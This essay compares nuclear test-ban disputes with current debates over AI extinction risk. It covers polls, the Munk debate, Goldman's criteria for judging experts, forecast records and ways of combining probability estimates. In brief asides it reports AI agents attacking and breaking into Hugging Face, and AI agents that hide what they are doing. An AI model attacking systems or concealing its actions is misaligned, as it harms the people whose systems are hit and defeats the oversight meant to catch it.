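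The gaps were only 22 to 31 points for scientists writing about nuclear waste disposal, so the effect depends on how closely people associate a subject with their side in politics. The experiment also measured opinions of an imaginary author, not of a policy. In another experiment, Kahan reported that people who are good with numbers are especially prone to interpret data to fit their group's opinion, but Emil Persson and colleagues found no clear sign of this when they repeated it in 2021.

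Eva Thomm and colleagues developed a questionnaire in 2015 that sorts people's explanations for disagreement among experts into four kinds: researchers used different methods, the subject is complicated, some researchers are incompetent, or some have an interest in the answer. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans with less education and weaker reasoning skills were more inclined to blame incompetence, while others put more weight on the complexity of the world. The explanation people choose matters for how they judge a proposed limit, because someone who thinks the danger of AI is hard to predict may want to be careful, while someone who thinks one side is incompetent or self-interested can ignore that side.

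The way journalists present a dispute can make experts seem more divided than they are. In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler gave people the exact number of economists on each side of several questions. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. Those who read the comments saw less difference between questions on which nearly all the economists agreed and questions on which they were split, even though they had the numbers too. A television debate between one scientist from each side has the same defect, because viewers have to remember how many scientists hold each view.

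These experiments are only a rough guide to the disputes over testing and AI, because most of them measured what happens when people learn about a consensus that already exists. Climate researchers could truthfully tell people that 97 percent of scientists agreed. AI researchers have no such consensus either way on extinction, so anyone describing their views accurately would have to say that they are split and that many are unsure.

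### Polls on AI

Americans are much gloomier about AI than the people who build and study it. Optimistic researchers have not made the public optimistic, whatever they have achieved with officials. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Among the experts, 56 percent thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Half of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 percent of the experts.

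The figures for extinction are lower but still large. In mid-2025 YouGov found that 43 percent of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. That October the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, published a poll of 2,000 adults in which 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe, and 5 percent wanted developers to go as fast as possible. The institute campaigns for the majority's position, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But Gallup found similar support for caution in a spring 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people, conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with keeping America ahead in technology. In that survey, 80 percent preferred rules on AI safety even if development slowed down.

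All these surveys took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and Jacob Coxon resigned that September. Both events have probably increased concern.

The public trusts scientists more than it trusts AI companies. Late in 2024, 76 percent of Americans, including 88 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans, told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In Pew's survey on AI, 59 percent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop it responsibly. This difference ought to help Hinton and Bengio, who can present themselves as independent scientists. It may also help LeCun when he accuses the big companies of trying to control AI, though he now runs a company too.

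Fewer experiments have tested how people respond to warnings about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi came closest to testing the scientists' dispute in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is evidence against Ng and others' complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from real problems. But each group read only one kind of headline, so the experiments don't show what people think after hearing both a warning and a rebuttal.

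### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate in Toronto on AI risk. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed them. According to the organizers' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the venue, Roy Thomson Hall, was sold out.

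Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. The skeptics then gained 3 percent according to Munk Debates (2023), or 4 percent according to the technology blog Global Nerdy. Under the rules the side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

The organizers wrote that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but comparing the totals from the two votes can't show this. If 10 percent had moved toward the skeptics and 7 percent had moved away from them, the totals would also have changed by 3 points. Readers could know how many people changed their minds only if the organizers had published each person's two votes together.

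The result is weak evidence in other ways. People who buy tickets to a debate about AI are more interested in the subject than most and may have firmer opinions. The vote had no control group and no later follow-up. The motion was also vague, since a person who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could reasonably have voted either way. Still, the majority was almost unchanged after two hours of argument between winners of the same Turing Award, so the vote doesn't support the idea that people abandon their views when they hear eminent scientists contradict each other.

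### Why support for caution leads to so little action

The nuclear polls suggest several reasons why Congress has not made AI companies slow down, even if most Americans want them to.

People can support a policy without caring much about it. When pollsters read out a list of issues, an average of 34 percent of Americans said they were interested in nuclear testing. But when Gallup asked people four times in 1959 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, between 1 and 3 percent mentioned testing. Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern with climate change. Most Americans wanted the government to act on it, but only a minority called it a high priority. In June 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio had signed the month before, and 59 percent agreed with it. But only 4 percent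 chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 percent who chose nuclear war. A senator who ignores such weakly held opinions may lose very few votes.

Graham argues that the size of the majority matters too. In his account, a popular president can defy a majority of 50 to 59 percent, but doing so gives political opponents an opening to fight back. He thinks this happened when Eisenhower suspended tests and Kennedy continued the suspension, although most Americans wanted to keep testing. Above 60 percent, public support influences policy even when powerful agencies are opposed, and above 80 percent it overwhelms opposition. He points to the partial test ban, which more than 80 percent supported in the most favorable poll of 1963. Twenty-three senators regularly voted against Kennedy on related issues, so opponents needed only about a dozen more votes to defeat the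 treaty, but just 19 senators voted no. The AI polls don't fit this pattern well. Support for safety rules had reached 80 percent in Gallup's survey by 2025, and more than a year later Congress had still not passed a law to restrain the leading developers. Graham derived his thresholds from four arms-control cases between 1945 and 1980, and they may not apply to the regulation of companies. Even in the test-ban case, he thinks the immediate reason the government took up the issue was that Eisenhower had come to favor an agreement. A large majority may achieve much less under a president who doesn't want to act.

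Politicians can also misread the public. Graham found that Kennedy's advisers did not know how popular a mutual ban was, and that Kennedy learned this partly from how crowds responded to his speeches. By then he had chosen to seek a partial ban. Some of his advisers believed he later regretted not trying for a comprehensive one. Better polling probably would not have been enough to secure a comprehensive ban, since a private count that spring had put it about ten votes short in the Senate.

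Party leaders also influence opinion. Democrats and Republicans held similar views on testing for most of the 1950s, but they divided sharply in 1956, when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president, called for an end to hydrogen bomb tests and Eisenhower opposed him. The gap lasted about six months after the election. College graduates, who presumably read the most about the scientists' arguments, had supported testing more than other Americans did. They became the strongest supporters of a mutual ban only after Eisenhower began to favor one in 1957, so they seem to have followed the president rather than the scientists.

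AI had not divided the parties this way by 2025, when 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans in Gallup's survey preferred safety rules to faster development. The following year, President Trump called the danger a hoax in several posts, which gave Republicans a reason to change their minds, though several Republican senators contradicted him. If the parties do divide, the experiments on climate change suggest that voters will start to judge Hinton and LeCun by which party quotes them.

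The poll questions don't ask people what they would choose if China refused to slow down, which is the hardest choice. Nearly everyone will say they want AI to be safe, just as nearly everyone in 1955 would have liked a world without hydrogen bombs. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent preferred safety rules to speed, but 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent must have given both answers. Like the people who told Harris in 1963 that they favored both a test ban and American tests, they may want a limit that also binds the rival. Supporters of a slowdown can quote the first figure and opponents the second. The interviewers of 1955 got a clearer answer by asking first whether America should stop alone and then whether everyone should stop together.

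## How an outsider can judge between eminent experts

When Senator Kuchel asked in 1963 how to choose between scientists who disagreed, Libby told him to make up his own mind. That was honest but not much help to someone who couldn't check the physics. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice can ever have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

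1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals'
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

### Arguments, credentials and numbers

A novice cannot check most of what experts say to each other, which Goldman calls esoteric. But a novice can notice when one expert in a debate answers every point and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thinks answering every point is a modest sign of greater expertise. He is wary of quick and fluent replies, because a practiced debater can give them without knowing more. Teller was the better performer on television in 1958, yet Pauling was probably right that fallout would cause cancer.

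This test can fail because a novice may not be able to tell a real answer from one that only sounds like an answer. Concessions are easier to recognize. Bethe wanted a nuclear test ban, but he immediately accepted the decoupling theory, which hurt his side's case. That was a good reason to trust him on other matters.

Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider the basics. Credentials can't help anyone choose between Hinton and LeCun, who shared a Turing Award.

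Counting experts seems more promising. Suppose an expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. Her endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so a novice who started with even odds should now think the claim 80 percent likely. If a second, equally good expert reaches the same conclusion independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the second expert always repeats the first, his agreement was certain whether or not the claim was true, and the probability stays at 80 percent. Goldman shows that an expert who copies the first only some of the time, say 40 percent, also adds nothing if he is as likely to copy her when she is wrong as when she is right. The second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he might have noticed a mistake by the first.

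Few of the 9,000 scientists who signed Pauling's petition can have done their own calculations. The three Atomic Energy Commission scientists who independently reached estimates like his for carbon-14 provided better evidence than most of the signatures, especially since they worked for the agency that ran the tests. Jordan told Cerf that young employees of AI companies live in a world where talk of superintelligence is commonplace. If so, their hundreds of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* represent far fewer separate judgments. But they work for rival companies and see different unreleased models, so they can't all be copying one another. The skeptics have the same problem, since many of them follow LeCun, and surveys of AI researchers show too wide a spread of opinion for a simple count to settle the question.

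### Interests on both sides

A novice should prefer an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. Goldman adds that interests can distort sincere opinions. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. Bias is harder to spot when everyone in a field gains from the same conclusion.

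An institution's interests are a reason to check what its scientists say, but they don't reliably predict what each scientist will say. Livermore and Los Alamos both needed tests to do their jobs, yet the director of Los Alamos supported the 1963 treaty.

LeCun's commercial interests have changed. While he led research at Meta, the company was giving its models away, and legal limits on open models would have hurt it. In January 2025, speaking as a Meta vice president, he predicted that open models would dominate proprietary ones, according to the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. His present company, AMI Labs, needs investors to believe that language models are not enough. But he was dismissing fears of extinction years before he founded it, and his opinions presumably led him to found it.

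He makes the same kind of charge against the companies that warn about AI. He told Axios that their chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Yet he told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both claims can be true only if the warnings impress investors while frightening everyone else. Jordan thinks companies that are about to go public want an excuse for missing their targets, so that they can tell shareholders they were busy saving humanity. He also says they want total control over how governments regulate them.

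Anthropic denies part of this charge. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which are models that anyone can download. In the same statement, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A crackdown would hinder cheaper competitors, so the suspicion has some basis.

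The biggest difference between the two cases is that Livermore's leading scientists opposed a limit on their work, while *Pacing the Frontier* asks for help in preparing a limit on its signers' work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. People rarely ask for limits on their own work, so such requests deserve more weight than a company's praise for its products.

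The signatures don't deserve full weight, because signing required little sacrifice and a slowdown that bound every company would leave the leading companies ahead. Resigning requires a larger sacrifice, as Coxon's decision to give up his shares suggests, but Jordan says people who leave already have their stock options. Critics of AI have interests too. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, depends on donors who worry about AI.

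### Scoring old predictions

Goldman suspects that track records are the novice's best evidence. Nobody in Santa Fe can check today whether astronomers are right about an eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see for themselves. An expert whose forecasts keep coming true probably knows the subject. But whoever judges the record must choose the forecasts fairly, and Teller did not when he told Strauss that his rivals' advice had been "invariably wrong".

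| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Teller, 1963: Soviet tests have probably produced a "decisive lead" | Neither country built a defense that could stop a large missile attack |
| Teller, 1984: one X-ray laser the size of a desk might destroy all Soviet land-based missiles | Nobody built a working weapon |
| Teller, 1986: the Soviet Union will stay permanently ahead in military matters | The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
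| Pauling, 1957: fallout will cause cancer and, each year, 15,000 births with inherited defects | Probably right about cancer, much too high on inherited defects |
| Hinton, 2016: AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about the profession, partly right about reading scans |
| LeCun, 2022: no model will learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong within about a year |
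| LeCun, 2025: in three to five years, nobody sensible will build AI around language models | Not due until 2028 to 2030 |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90 percent of code within three to six months | Too early, but Claude wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026 |

The X-ray laser was Teller's worst failure. In the early 1980s Livermore physicists hoped to use a nuclear explosion in space to power beams of X-rays that would destroy missiles in flight. In December 1983 Teller wrote to President Reagan's science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase, and a year later he wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser, about a desk-sized version. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought the letters were badly misleading. The laboratory's director refused to send his corrections, and Woodruff gave up his post in 1985. Scientists at Los Alamos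 found that Livermore's instruments had exaggerated the brightness of the beam, and by 1992 the government had abandoned the project. Much of the evidence was secret, so an outsider in 1984 had little to judge by except Teller's record, including his earlier promise of an absolutely clean bomb.

In a 1996 debate published by the Hoover Institution, Sidney Drell said that many claims for Reagan's missile defense program had been unrealistic. Teller replied that he had come to place his hopes in non-nuclear defenses, in which small objects collide with missiles. The United States later deployed a few dozen interceptors of this kind to defend against small attacks, so this idea has done better than his earlier one.

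Teller was a better judge of Soviet intentions than of Soviet strength. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Edward Teller* (1986), he pointed out that Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb for 18 months when American advisers proposed in 1949 that both countries hold back. He was also right to doubt that the testing moratorium would last. But he repeatedly overestimated what Soviet weapons could do and what his own laboratory could build.

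An outsider has to judge Pauling's record by subject as well. In the 1970s he claimed that large doses of vitamin C could help cancer patients, and trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. His claim was a serious mistake, but it is only weak evidence about his work on radiation.

LeCun's record on AI is mixed. In *Yann LeCun*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast recorded in early 2022, he called learning by filling in gaps "our best shot" at machine intelligence. Language models trained this way have since gone further than most people expected. In the same conversation, he gave the example of the table and said the information wasn't in any text. At Davos in January 2025, he said that language models were incapable of reasoning or complex planning, and that nobody knew how to build AI agents. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the autumn of 2026, an internal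 OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. LeCun now exempts mathematics and software from his criticism.

LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better, though his boldest forecast is still open. AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that "nobody in their right mind" would keep using current generative AI models as the central part of an AI system. A year later, Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that training language models would never produce human-level intelligence. Because that forecast has no end date, it could be proved wrong but never confirmed.

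In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists other skeptical forecasts that failed. In 2022, for example, Pinker, a psychologist, doubted that larger models would stop making mistakes such as failing to add one trophy to two others. GPT-4 could do that sum the next year. Alexander is himself worried about AI risk and chose the examples, so his list can't show how often skeptics are wrong.

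The worried camp has also made mistakes, mostly about how quickly AI would change people's lives. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. In 2025 American hospitals were short of them, and he conceded that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Amodei has forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, contrasts this with official figures showing that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2 percent in September 2025 to 6.4 percent the following March. But those figures cover all kinds of work, and the period for Amodei's forecast has not ended.

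A tournament organized by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 avoids the problem of selection, because everyone answered the same questions in advance. AI experts gave an 8.6 percent chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it 2.3 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated the chance, but the experts, who also saw more danger of extinction, were less wrong.

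On the whole, the skeptics have underestimated what AI can do, while the people who warn about it have overestimated how fast it changes hospitals and offices. The skeptics' record should make an outsider doubt LeCun's assurances that dangerous abilities are far away, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would turn on people. A few forecasts are also weak evidence of expertise. An expert who is right 60 percent of the time has a 68 percent chance of getting at least three out of five forecasts right, and one who is right 40 percent of the time has a 32 percent chance. Getting three or more right therefore only about doubles the odds that an expert is the better of the two.

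### Expertise in building and expertise in risk

When Hinton made his forecast about radiologists, he knew more about image recognition than almost anyone, but he knew less about hospitals, where radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for their reports. People who build a technology can usually say what it will do in a laboratory, but its effects on society depend on many things they haven't studied.

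Teller faced this problem in 1945, when the physicist Leo Szilard sent him a petition against using the atomic bomb on Japan without demonstrating it first. Teller didn't sign, because Oppenheimer persuaded him that physicists did not know enough to advise on the bomb's use. He told his interviewer in 1986 that he still regretted not signing, because he thought giving such advice was part of a scientist's responsibility. Oppenheimer was right that physicists could not predict how Japan's leaders would react to a demonstration. But physicists should not have stayed silent either, because officials needed them to explain what a demonstration would look like.

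Fame can also draw attention to experts in the wrong field. Teller was a physicist and Pauling a chemist, while the best evidence on low doses of radiation came from geneticists. An outsider in 1957 would have done better to read the geneticist Edward Lewis than either of them.

The risk of extinction from AI raises questions in several fields. AI researchers know most about whether training makes systems deceptive. Security specialists are better placed to judge whether companies can contain them, and historians and political scientists know more about how governments respond to warnings. LeCun sometimes accepts this division of labor. He told Axios that people should ask economists about jobs, not the heads of AI companies, and at Davos he prefaced an answer about values by saying the subject was not his specialty. But his confidence that well-meaning people with better AI will defeat criminals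 is also a belief about society, and his Turing Award doesn't make it more reliable. Jordan complains that Hinton has never created a company serving real people, but that experience would help Hinton predict which products will sell, not whether a machine could deceive its makers.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts' judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts share novices' biases. This seems too sweeping for fields such as weather forecasting, where experts learn every day whether they were right. It is more plausible for human extinction, because nobody has been able to practice predicting it.

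### Combining two estimates

An official who can't choose between two experts may want to combine their estimates. Suppose one puts the extinction risk at 0.01 percent and the other at 20 percent. The ordinary average is:

(0.01 + 20) ÷ 2 ≈ 10 percent

This nearly ignores the skeptic, since the answer would still be 10 percent if he had said one in a million. The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

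skeptic's odds = 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0001

other expert's odds = 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

combined odds = √(0.0001 × 0.25) = 0.005, or about 0.5 percent

The same two opinions give results that differ by a factor of 20. The ordinary average makes sense if the official thinks one expert's figure is right but can't tell which. The geometric mean makes more sense if she thinks both are probably wrong, one much too low and the other much too high. It also handles new evidence more consistently. If a discovery doubles each expert's odds, it doubles the combined odds too, which is not true of the ordinary average.

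An outsider who applies Goldman's criteria might trust one expert more than the other. The table shows what happens if she gives the skeptic's estimate three-quarters of the weight, or if that estimate is exactly zero.

| Method | Equal weights | Three-quarters weight on the skeptic | Equal weights, skeptic says zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0% |

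The geometric mean multiplies the estimates together, so a single estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero, even if a thousand other scientists say 99 percent. An official who recorded LeCun's lack of concern as a zero would let him decide the question alone. She should ask him whether he means one in a thousand or one in a billion, because nobody has evidence that could justify an exact zero for machines that don't exist yet.

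### Acting without agreement

Experts can disagree enormously about a risk and still have reason to support the same precaution. A simple way to value a precaution is:

expected lives saved = chance of the disaster × number of people who would die × share of the risk that the precaution removes

Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an expected 80,000 lives by the skeptic's estimate of 0.01 percent, and 160 million by the other expert's estimate of 20 percent. At $1 million per life, far less than American regulators use, the precaution is worth $80 billion even by the skeptic's estimate. Incident reporting, outside testing and research on verification would cost much less than that. The two experts should therefore both want these measures if they agree that they would work, even though their estimates differ by a factor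 of 2,000. Their disagreement would matter a great deal in deciding on a long ban on superintelligence, which could cost far more than $80 billion in lost benefits.

The most serious objection is that precautions can cause disasters too. Teller thought that ending nuclear tests might expose the United States to conquest, and Ng thinks that slowing AI could leave people less protected against pandemics. In the example, the precaution lowers the skeptic's estimate of the extinction risk by one in 100,000. If it also raised the chance of an equally terrible event by the same amount, perhaps by helping a reckless rival, the benefit would disappear. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small. An official who acts on every tiny chance of an enormous loss could justify almost any policy, as well as its opposite.

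This objection is very strong when a probability is only a guess about something nobody has observed. It is weaker when there is evidence for part of the danger, as there was for radiation and is for AI agents that hide what they are doing. It is also weaker against precautions that governments can reverse. When the Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961, the United States resumed underground testing two weeks later. This counts against a reply Teller could have made, that a country might never recover a lost military lead.
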